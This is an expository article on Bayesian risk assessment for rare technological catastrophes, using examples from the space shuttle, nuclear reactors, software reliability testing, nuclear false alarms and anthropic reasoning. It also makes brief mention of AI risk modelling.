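# Bayesian Risk Assessment for Technological Catastrophes That Are Hard to Test

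## Bayesian probability and the kinds of unknown

Bayesian risk assessment assigns probabilities to harmful events and revises them as evidence comes in. Engineers have long used it for accidents in nuclear plants and spacecraft, and some researchers now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It is most useful for accidents that have happened rarely or never, because analysts can't estimate their probability just by counting past cases.

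Technological catastrophes are hard to test for different reasons. Some cannot be staged, so no government can measure by experiment how often a false alarm would lead to nuclear war. Others are too rare to turn up in trials. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, counts three core-melt accidents in 15,080 reactor-years of commercial operation up to the end of 2012, so a forty-year trial of a single reactor would almost certainly have shown none. Test conditions can also differ from use. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA had models of the damage that loose insulating foam could do to the wing, but it had not properly validated them over the whole range of flight conditions. A technology may also change faster than evidence about it gathers. A developer may well retire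 an AI system before the system's record is long enough to learn from. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives sparse data and rapid change as reasons why any model of AI risk needs constant updating.

### What "risk" means

Many analysts start from the definition in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario forms a triplet with its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole list of triplets.

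That differs from the shorter common formula, probability multiplied by consequence, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives first. Kaplan and Garrick thought the shorter formula misleading because it equates a small chance of great damage with a large chance of small damage. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing one person both come to one expected death, but few people would regard them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the list and draw it as a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The reactor risk studies of the 1970s made such curves familiar.

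They also separated risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, and it becomes a risk only when it has some likelihood of causing harm. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. Touzet and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI when they object that developers mostly measure their models' capabilities. A dangerous capability is a hazard. To assess the risk, an analyst must also work out who would use the capability, against what target, and how that would cause harm.

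The definition's weak point is its first question, because analysts can list only the scenarios they have thought of. Garrick later wrote that the charge of incompleteness stood out over all other criticisms of quantitative risk analysis.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The answer to the second question is a probability, which can mean either a frequency, the share of repeated trials in which something happens, or a degree of belief, a number for how confident someone is given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" only for the degree of belief and called the other "frequency". Only the degree of belief makes sense for an event that will happen once or not at all.

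They used a lottery basket to give such a number a fixed meaning. The basket holds well-mixed coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, and someone is about to draw one blindfolded. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence an onlooker should have that the number drawn will be 632 or less. Anyone who gives 0.632 as the probability that a horse will win tomorrow is claiming to be exactly as confident about the horse as about the coupon.

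The standard objection to degrees of belief is that they are subjective, so an analyst can choose whatever values he likes. Kaplan and Garrick answered, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that two rational people with identical information must arrive at the same probability. Many Bayesians disagree. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician and a founder of the subjective school, held that two people can each be perfectly consistent, share all their evidence and still assign different probabilities. This dispute hardly matters where data are plentiful, because the data soon outweigh people's initial beliefs, but it matters a good deal for a catastrophe without precedent.

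### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a degree of belief. Write H for a hypothesis, E for a piece of evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone takes the evidence into account, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The awkward term is P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence. It drops out if one writes the same equation for "not H" and divides the first by the second:

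P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds are another way of writing a probability, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, even if the evidence looks impressive.

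Suppose a factory knows that one in ten of its machines has a hidden defect. Its test catches 80% of the defective machines and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. A defective machine passes with probability 0.20 and a sound one with probability 0.95, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. When a machine passes, the odds that it is defective fall from 1:9 to about 1:43, which is a probability of 2.3%. Counting machines gives the same answer. Of 1,000 machines, 100 are defective, of which 20 pass, and 900 are sound, of which 855 pass. So 20 of the 875 machines that pass are defective, or 2.3%. Had the machine failed, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.80/0.05, or 16, and the probability of a defect would have risen to 64%, which means that more than a third of the machines that fail are sound.

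Passing a second test lowers the probability of a defect only to the extent that a defective machine that passed the first test could fail the second. If the two results are independent, the factory multiplies by 0.21 again and the probability drops to about 0.5%. But defective machines may pass because the test never puts any load on the cracked part. They would then pass every time, and the probability of a defect after the second test would still be a little over 2%.

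### Chance and ignorance

The factory owner faces two kinds of uncertainty. This particular machine either is or is not defective, and the owner does not know which. Risk analysts call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Whether a machine with a loose part will jam on Tuesday may be a matter of chance, even for someone who knows everything about its construction. Analysts call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty. More evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

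A single probability can hide the difference between chance and ignorance. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and a second has an unknown bias, where every bias from "never heads" to "always heads" seems equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin but 1 in 11 for the second, because a coin that has come up heads several times probably favours heads. Not knowing the bias means the second coin's tosses cannot be treated as independent. Likewise, if identical machines may share an undiscovered weakness, treating their failures as independent can badly understate the chance that many of them fail.

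Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this by widening their definition. The analyst gives each scenario a probability distribution over its possible frequencies instead of a single probability. The single risk curve becomes a family of curves, and the analyst can then say, for example, with 90% confidence that damage of a given size occurs at or below a given rate.

Touzet and colleagues see the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often cannot examine the models. An optimisation procedure fitted the models' inner workings to data, whereas engineers design an aeroplane part by part. When Touzet and colleagues wrote, interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside such models, had reduced this ignorance only a little. They also doubted that observing a model in the laboratory could give certainty about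 its behaviour elsewhere.

### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and underappreciated risks

A known unknown is a hazard or quantity that the assessors have identified but whose probability, size or value they are unsure of, such as the failure rate of a new type of valve. An unknown unknown is a hazard that no assessor has identified. An underappreciated risk falls between the two, because the assessors have identified the hazard but badly underestimate its importance.

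Benjamin and colleagues argue that the two shuttle disasters came from underappreciated risks, which people often mistake for unknown unknowns after an accident. NASA knew before Challenger was lost in 1986 that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and it knew before Columbia was lost that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. It underestimated both dangers, largely because earlier successes had made it overconfident and because it had not validated its models well enough. The distinction affects what an organisation can do about a risk. It can reduce a known unknown by measurement, and correct an underappreciated risk by taking seriously the evidence it already has. For an unknown unknown, it can only search more widely and leave some margin.

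The vocabulary comes from aerospace and weapons procurement, although scattered uses go back at least to 1950. In a 1968 study for the Aerospace Industries Association, Hudson Drake of the contractor North American Rockwell tried to explain why weapons programmes kept running over budget. According to *Adapting to Flexible Response*, an official Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office, Drake distinguished known technical problems, whose costs a contractor could estimate quite precisely, from "unanticipated unknowns", whose costs the contractor could not estimate at all. The history gives the example of the C-5A transport aircraft, whose steel brakes proved inadequate, so the programme had to develop new ones from beryllium. Engineers soon shortened "unknown unknowns" to "unk-unks". According to A Way with Words' *unk-unk* entry, *Time* was reporting by March 1970 that aerospace men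 were suffering badly from them, and the word spread from aerospace to military, government and corporate use.

Most people know the phrase from Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense. At a Pentagon briefing on 12 February 2002, a reporter asked whether there was evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that no direct link existed. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and that the last tend to be the difficult ones. The transcript, CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), also shows that someone then asked whether the Iraqi link was itself an unknown unknown, and that Rumsfeld declined to say. By the definitions above, it was a known unknown, because the reporter had just named the possibility.

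Rumsfeld added that he could have answered with the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is wrong as a general rule. If finding evidence of a link would have raised the odds of one, then searching and finding nothing must lower them. The size of the drop depends on the likelihood ratio. A thorough search that finds nothing lowers the odds a lot, and a casual one hardly changes them. Rumsfeld did have a real error in mind. The author's note to his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, traces the phrase "known unknowns" to William Graham, a former head of NASA who served with him on a commission on missile threats in the late 1990s. Its members worried that some intelligence briefers, having no information about a foreign missile activity, concluded that it had not happened and would not. Some of those missile programmes turned out to be further along than the United States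 had thought.

Whether something is unknown depends on who is assessing the risk. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate this with a case in Los Angeles, where somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said it was safe to reach in for his post, because the snake was an unknown unknown to him, but anyone who knew about it would have said it was risky. Knowledge can also differ in this way within one organisation. i2Insights' *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects* points out that investigations of shuttle disasters, train derailments and terrorist attacks commonly find that someone working on the project knew the crucial fact but that it never reached the people in charge.

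The Comet, an early British jet airliner, shows how hard it can be to sort unknowns into kinds, even afterwards. Three Comets broke up in flight within a year. Investigators then flexed the wings of a real aircraft and pumped its cabin pressure up and down, and after some three thousand cycles a crack opened near a window. The designers had overlooked the stress that built up around the rivet holes there, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series. Engineers had studied metal fatigue since the nineteenth century, so the hazard was well known in general, but nobody seems to have considered it at that spot on the Comet.

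### Checking stated probabilities

One standard for judging degrees of belief is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give 10% will happen. But a forecaster who gives the long-run average rain frequency every day will be well calibrated and still won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The rule is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes p and states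 q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. The score is hard to use for catastrophes because it depends on outcomes. If one analyst gives a disaster 1 in 1,000, another gives it 1 in 100,000, and it does not happen, their scores differ by about one millionth. This is one reason disputes over AI risk estimates are so hard to settle.

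## What a record without a catastrophe shows

Each safe flight or year of peace in a long record is slightly more probable if the risk of catastrophe is low than if it is high, so it should lower the estimated risk, though usually by less than people expect.

### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose that every trial fails with the same unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent, so that one outcome has no bearing on the next. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. One way to put a ceiling on p is to ask how large it could be before such a run became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the ceiling is the solution of

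(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean trials the 95% upper bound on p is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%.

The same equation gives the number of trials a claim requires. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, used it to design tests for software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. To show with 95% confidence that the software mistakes fewer than 5% of under-age customers for adults, it must classify about 60 under-age faces without an error. A limit ten times lower, 0.5%, requires ten times as many faces, about 600, and 0.2% requires about 1,500. They treated the equation as a rule of thumb because the chance of failure varies from face to face. They also set the software's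 age threshold after the test, at the level that produced no errors, and warned that this could make the software look more reliable than it is.

The "95%" means that if p were 3/n or more, a record this long without a catastrophe would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because assigning a probability to p requires a prior.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n successes the posterior is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and its average is

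∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

With s failures in n trials the estimate becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession.

Laplace's uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), a member of the family of beta distributions. A Beta(a, b) prior works as if the analyst had already seen a failures and b successes, so after s failures in n real trials the estimate is (a + s)/(a + b + n). Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, preferred Beta(½, ½) because he wanted a rule that gives the same prior whether the analyst works with the probability of failure, its logarithm or the odds. If the real trials include no failures, the estimate is roughly a/n when n is large, and a comes entirely from the prior.

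### The 24 flights before Challenger

The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a vehicle before Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, in January 1986. Just before that launch, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3/24, or 12.5%, on the chance of losing a vehicle on a given flight (11.7% if the equation is solved exactly). Laplace's rule would have given an estimate of 1/26, or 3.8%, and the Jeffreys prior an estimate of 0.5/25, or 2%.

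These figures differ partly because 12.5% is an upper limit and the other two are averages. The upper limit that p has only a 5% probability of exceeding is 11.3% with the uniform prior and 7.6% with the Jeffreys prior. The remaining gap is due to the choice of prior, which still matters a good deal after only 24 flights.

None of these averages is close to 1 in 100,000, which NASA's managers gave as the chance of losing a shuttle, according to Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident. Working engineers told him it was closer to 1 in 100. The clean record was almost no help in settling that disagreement. The probability of 24 safe flights was 0.9998 if the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000 and 0.786 if it was 1 in 100, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in the managers' favour.

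The loss of flight 25 moved the odds much further. A failure is 1,000 times as probable at 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000, so after allowing for the 24 successes, the full record favours the engineers' figure by a factor of nearly 800. Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the managers' figure would have moved to about 1,270 to 1 after flight 24 and to about 1.3 to 1 after flight 25.

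It would have taken about 300 safe flights in a row to favour the managers' figure by 20 to 1. The shuttle programme flew only 135 times and lost two vehicles.

The calculation also treats the flights as interchangeable. Challenger's last launch was on a much colder morning than any earlier shuttle launch, so the 24 previous launches were poor evidence about how the rubber seals would behave that day.

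### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Regulators require some systems to fail far less often than a few hundred trials could show. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought the figure reasonable in itself, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But they doubted that anyone could show that complex software met it.

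Their argument is a continuous version of the calculation above. The software fails at an unknown constant rate, the assessor's prior for that rate is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, and the software has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for at least another t hours is then

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ.

An assessor with no prior belief can set a to 1 and b to 0. The probability that software lasts another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is then t₀/(t₀ + t). So software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and even odds of lasting a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing. A strong prior can make up for missing test hours, but the conclusion then comes almost entirely from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an assessor who wants a median time to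 failure of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours before testing starts.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA's Langley Research Center using classical statistics. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or on average about one failure every ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

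Repairing faults as they appear shortens the testing needed, but not nearly enough. Butler and Finelli took six experimental programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and assumed that the improvement would continue at the same pace. Removing the last bug necessary to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explained that programmers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving a large number that each rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the software then needs another long run without failures.

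Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only about 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate would save no time.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from outside the tests. If a company has used the same development method on five earlier systems, and all of them were good enough, the rule of succession gives a 1/7 chance (about 14%) that the next one won't be. The company might also have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. That helps, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof of correctness applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that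 description may be wrong. Together, this evidence supports a somewhat stronger claim, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged the basic message still valid. Computers had become fast and cheap enough to run very long simulated tests, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment, especially the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. An oracle that overlooks failures will produce a clean record for a bad system. They also pointed out that the 1993 paper had set no fixed limit beyond which nobody could validate software, although many people had cited it for one, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can pay for.

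Some practitioners concluded from the argument that asking for probabilities of design faults was a waste of effort. Others used it to defend certifying aircraft software by good practice alone, since nobody could demonstrate such probabilities anyway. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups. They argued that if a calculation shows only weak grounds for confidence in a system before it enters service, the public and the engineers are better off knowing.

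### Taking the worst defensible prior

Because so much depends on the prior, an assessor should be able to defend it, but hardly anyone can defend the exact shape of a whole distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then reports the least favourable result from all the priors consistent with those beliefs.

An example in Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, concerns a safety system that acts only on demand, as a reactor's emergency shutdown does. The assessor is 75% confident that it fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000 and needs to know whether it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the least impressive value that the stated belief allows. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, where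 an unacceptable system is hardest to catch. After n clean tests the odds that the system meets its target are

3 × (0.99999 / 0.9999)ⁿ.

These odds reach 99 to 1, or 99% confidence, after about 39,000 tests.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how much more testing this caution requires. Under a uniform prior, an assessor who wants about 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed needs 4,602 tests without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, from one in a million to a second cut-off, and above that cut-off. The most pessimistic prior consistent with those three probabilities required between 39,000 and 47,000 tests without a failure, depending on the second cut-off. For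 predictions over 500 or 1,000 future demands, it required up to 52,000, where the uniform prior again required 4,602. The uniform prior therefore appears to reduce testing by roughly nine-tenths, but that reduction depends on the prior's shape within the three ranges, which an assessor may have chosen for convenience.

One failure raises the number of tests required for the 46-demand target to 9,229 under the uniform prior, and to between 52,000 and 63,000 under the conservative one.

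Salako and Muhammad accept that nobody believes the worst prior, since it allows only a handful of exact failure rates and rules out everything in between. The assessor holds the stated beliefs, and the worst prior is only a pessimistic reading that those beliefs do not exclude. They add that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim, so the worst prior for predicting the next 46 demands need not be the worst for bounding the failure rate. The method can also give a useless answer. If the assessor gives probabilities for only two ranges and the tests include even one failure, the guaranteed probability of future success is zero, however many successes there were. The method is well suited to deciding whether to accept a system, but it does not give a best estimate of the risk.

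### When clean tests lower confidence

All the calculations so far assume independent tests. This assumption fails if the test cases are all too easy, or if a faulty oracle misses every error, because then every test passes regardless of the software's quality. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allowed for dependence by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A system that fails with probability 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, however many there are.

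In one study, three assessors had different beta priors, each with an average failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and a 5% suspicion that the tests were positively correlated. As tests passed without a failure, the guaranteed confidence in the system rose at first, peaked and then fell towards zero for all three.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three possibilities:

- With probability 75%, the system fails once in 100,000 demands and the tests are independent.
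- With probability 20%, it fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands and the tests are independent.
- With probability 5%, it fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands and the tests are perfectly correlated.

The first 35,000 clean tests nearly rule out the possibility that the system is bad and the tests are independent, and confidence that the system is good rises from 75% to about 90%. Further clean tests lower that confidence, because even a good system should fail about once in 100,000 tests, whereas a bad system with correlated tests would almost certainly keep passing. Confidence in the good system falls to 85% after 100,000 clean tests, 43% after 300,000 and 9% after 500,000.

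Even a slight suspicion that tests are correlated can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In one of Salako and Zhao's calculations, 100,000 tests without a failure supported an upper bound of about 1 failure in 21,000 demands, at 99% confidence, if the tests were certainly independent. With a 0.35% suspicion that they were correlated, the bound at the same confidence was 1 failure in 10.

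Confidence does not collapse if the system might contain no faults, because a perfect system would also pass every test. Some reactor protection software may be simple enough to be fault-free. If an assessor gives a 70% probability to perfection and 5% to positive correlation, confidence levels off at about 93%. More testing would not raise it further, because a perfect system and a perfectly correlated one produce the same results.

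Oddly, a few failures can help an assessor gain confidence in a system. If test outcomes were perfectly correlated, the system would fail every test or none, so one failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao studied this for autonomous vehicles, whose software nobody expects to be perfect, and found that confidence in the system could then approach certainty, though only after many more miles. This doesn't happen if the assessor's initial suspicion of correlation is too strong.

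The falling curve is a worst case, so a real assessor's confidence need not fall. But the curve does show that, past some point, another hundred thousand clean tests are less useful than checking the tests themselves. One way to check them is to plant known faults and see whether the oracle catches them.

### Near misses

An analyst who counts only catastrophes gives a quiet year the same weight as a year that almost ended in disaster. Near misses are more common than disasters, so an analyst who can judge how close each one came has much more evidence for estimating the risk.

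The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for reactors since 1979. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports that a review panel urged the NRC in 1978 to analyse the precursors of serious accidents as they occurred, and that the NRC set up a programme shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, plant operators must report certain events, and NRC staff calculate a conditional core damage probability for the serious ones. This is the probability that the reactor core would be damaged, given the failures that actually occurred. If a plant loses its outside power supply, for example, the analyst asks how likely it was that the backup generators and pumps would fail as well. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, the staff calculate how much the fault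 raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in 1,000,000, as "important" at 1 in 10,000 and as "significant" at 1 in 1,000.

Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of the accident rate. If events with conditional probabilities c₁, c₂, …, cₖ occur during T reactor-years, the estimated frequency of core damage is

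(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / T.

Each near miss counts as a fraction of an accident, equal to the conditional probability that it would have led to core damage. Ten near misses with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each add up to one hundredth of a core-damage accident, while a simple count of accidents would be zero.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports 74 precursors at US plants from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the combined risk. Counting near misses without weighting them by severity would therefore be a poor measure of the danger, since one severe event could outweigh dozens of minor ones.

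The sum of the scores tends to be too high because it can count the same potential accident more than once. Suppose that core damage requires both a pump and a generator to fail, and that each fails independently in 1 year out of 100. The true frequency of core damage is then once in 10,000 years. But each pump failure gets a score of 1 in 100, the chance that the generator fails too, and each generator failure gets the same score for the pump. On average the scores add up to 2 in 10,000 a year, twice the true frequency. Statisticians have proposed corrections, and *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compared the plain sum with three alternatives on the records for 1990 to 1993.

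Other features of the method lower the estimate. The staff leave out events below the threshold, which varies by plant for some events. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off part of its outside power. Hunter's report gives a conditional probability of core damage of 6 in a million, but the threshold for that plant was 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor. More seriously, each conditional probability comes from a computer model of the plant. If the model omits a way for the accident to happen, it will give too low a probability for near misses that could have led to the accident in that way.

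In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler applied similar reasoning to a nuclear war that starts because one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack. In their model, false alarms arrive at random at some average rate, and each has some probability of passing every stage of review and leading to a launch order. Multiplying the two gives the annual rate of war. For the early stages they had public figures on American false alarms in the late 1970s and early 1980s. No alarm has ever led to a launch, so the probability of passing the last stage had to come largely from judgement. The result also depended heavily on whether a leader would launch during a calm period or only in a crisis. Their 90% range for the annual probability of such a war spanned more than two orders of magnitude.

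Rules for estimating risk from zero failures can't narrow that range much. Each serious false alarm that ended without a launch tested the final safeguard, which held, but there have been few such alarms. After five of them, Laplace's rule would put the probability that the next one leads to war at 1 in 7, and most of that figure comes from the prior. The near misses therefore provide decent evidence about how often warning systems go wrong, but very little about what a president would do.

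### Extrapolating from smaller accidents

Where small accidents are common, analysts can fit a curve to their sizes and extend it to sizes nobody has seen. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) did this for the cost of nuclear accidents. For accidents after Three Mile Island, the chance of exceeding a cost x was roughly proportional to x to the power −0.5 or −0.6. On such a curve, an accident ten times as costly is only three or four times as rare. The average cost is infinite unless something limits the largest accident, and a few events dominate the total. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in the data combined.

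Extending the curve assumes that the largest accidents come about in the same way as the small ones. Wheatley and colleagues found signs that the largest accidents are different. The very largest events, which they called "dragon kings", lay above the fitted curve. If big accidents involve a runaway process that small ones lack, data on small ones will understate the danger. In other technologies, a physical limit might cut the curve off early, and data on small accidents would then overstate the danger.

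### Records that only survivors can read

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record, so observers always find a past compatible with their existence, however dangerous their planet is. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this biases estimates of the most destructive risks, such as large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

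Their basic model has two numbers. In some past period a catastrophe strikes a planet with probability P, and if it strikes, observers survive (or still evolve later) with probability Q. Among planets that have observers at the end, the share with a catastrophe in its past is

PQ / (PQ + 1 − P).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. An estimate of the frequency of catastrophes based on the histories of inhabited planets would therefore be too low by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, that factor grows without limit.

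The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejected the claim of bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The case against the claim starts from the fact that survival is itself evidence. The philosopher John Leslie had earlier imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen. The prisoner could only have observed that he survived, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, a planet is more likely to have living observers and no catastrophes in its history if catastrophes are rare.

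Under one hypothesis P is 1%, and under another it is 50%, with Q at 10% under both. The probability that a planet has observers and no catastrophe in its past is 1 − P, so a clean history favours the lower figure by 0.99 to 0.50, or about 2 to 1. The shadow appears only if an analyst takes the existence of observers for granted, and therefore divides 1 − P by the probability that observers exist. The two probabilities then become 0.999 and 0.909, and the clean history favours the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1.

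A defender can reply that in a universe with enough planets, some observers would survive at either rate, so the existence of observers is not evidence for either rate. But a larger share of planets would survive at the lower rate. Whether that should matter to someone who already knows they are among the survivors is unresolved in anthropics, the study of how to reason from one's own existence. The firing-squad argument seems stronger here, because people know that this particular planet has survived, which was not guaranteed.

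A record that could never have contained an extinction cannot be used to count extinctions, and the absence of one does not mean that the rate is zero. It is safer to use evidence that would exist whatever had happened on Earth, such as the craters on the Moon. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall instead bounded the rate using how long humans have survived. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and if natural hazards had a 1 in 14,000 chance each year of ending the species, the probability of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. They judged that survivorship bias was unlikely to change their bounds.

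The dispute over the anthropic shadow matters less for recent technologies, because their record is so short. If the chance of a nuclear war that left no observers had been 1% a year, the probability of getting through the eighty years since 1945 would have been about 45%. Survival over that period therefore favors zero risk over a 1% annual risk by at most 2.2 to 1, even with no discount for the anthropic shadow. The rule of three gives an upper bound of nearly 4% a year.

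## Breaking a catastrophe into steps

A catastrophe may have no record even when the smaller failures that could lead to it are well documented. Reactor cores rarely melt, but pumps jam and generators fail to start often enough for engineers to measure the rates. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses such measurements to estimate the probability of an accident. The analyst lists the sequences of events that lead to the accident, estimates the probability of each step, and combines these probabilities.

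### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes, joining them with two kinds of gate. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event below it happens, while any one of them is enough at an OR gate. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate and uses P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) at an OR gate with two causes, which is close to the sum when both probabilities are small.

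Suppose a chemical works stores a liquid that boils if it gets warm. During a power cut, the refrigeration needs a compressor and at least one of two backup generators. Each generator fails to start 1 time in 100, and the compressor fails 1 time in 10,000. The works loses its cooling if both generators fail (an AND gate) or the compressor fails (an OR gate above it), so the probability per power cut is about

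0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0002.

With one power cut every ten years, that comes to one loss of cooling in 50,000 years.

An event tree runs forwards from a first mishap, here the power cut, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Suppose the tank has a relief vent that sticks 1 time in 20. The tree then has three endings: the liquid stays cold, it boils off through the vent and the neighbours have to leave, or the tank bursts, which happens about once in a million years. Each ending is one of Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios, with its own probability and damage. Analysts often use an event tree to set out the order of events and fault trees to estimate the probability at each branch.

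### When backups fail together

The once-in-a-million-years figure depends on the generators failing independently. Suppose instead that one generator failure in ten comes from something that stops both machines, such as contaminated fuel or a flooded basement. Each generator still fails 1 time in 100, but the probability that both fail is now

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108,

almost eleven times the earlier figure. The works loses its cooling once in about 8,500 years instead of 50,000, and the tank bursts once in about 170,000 years instead of a million.

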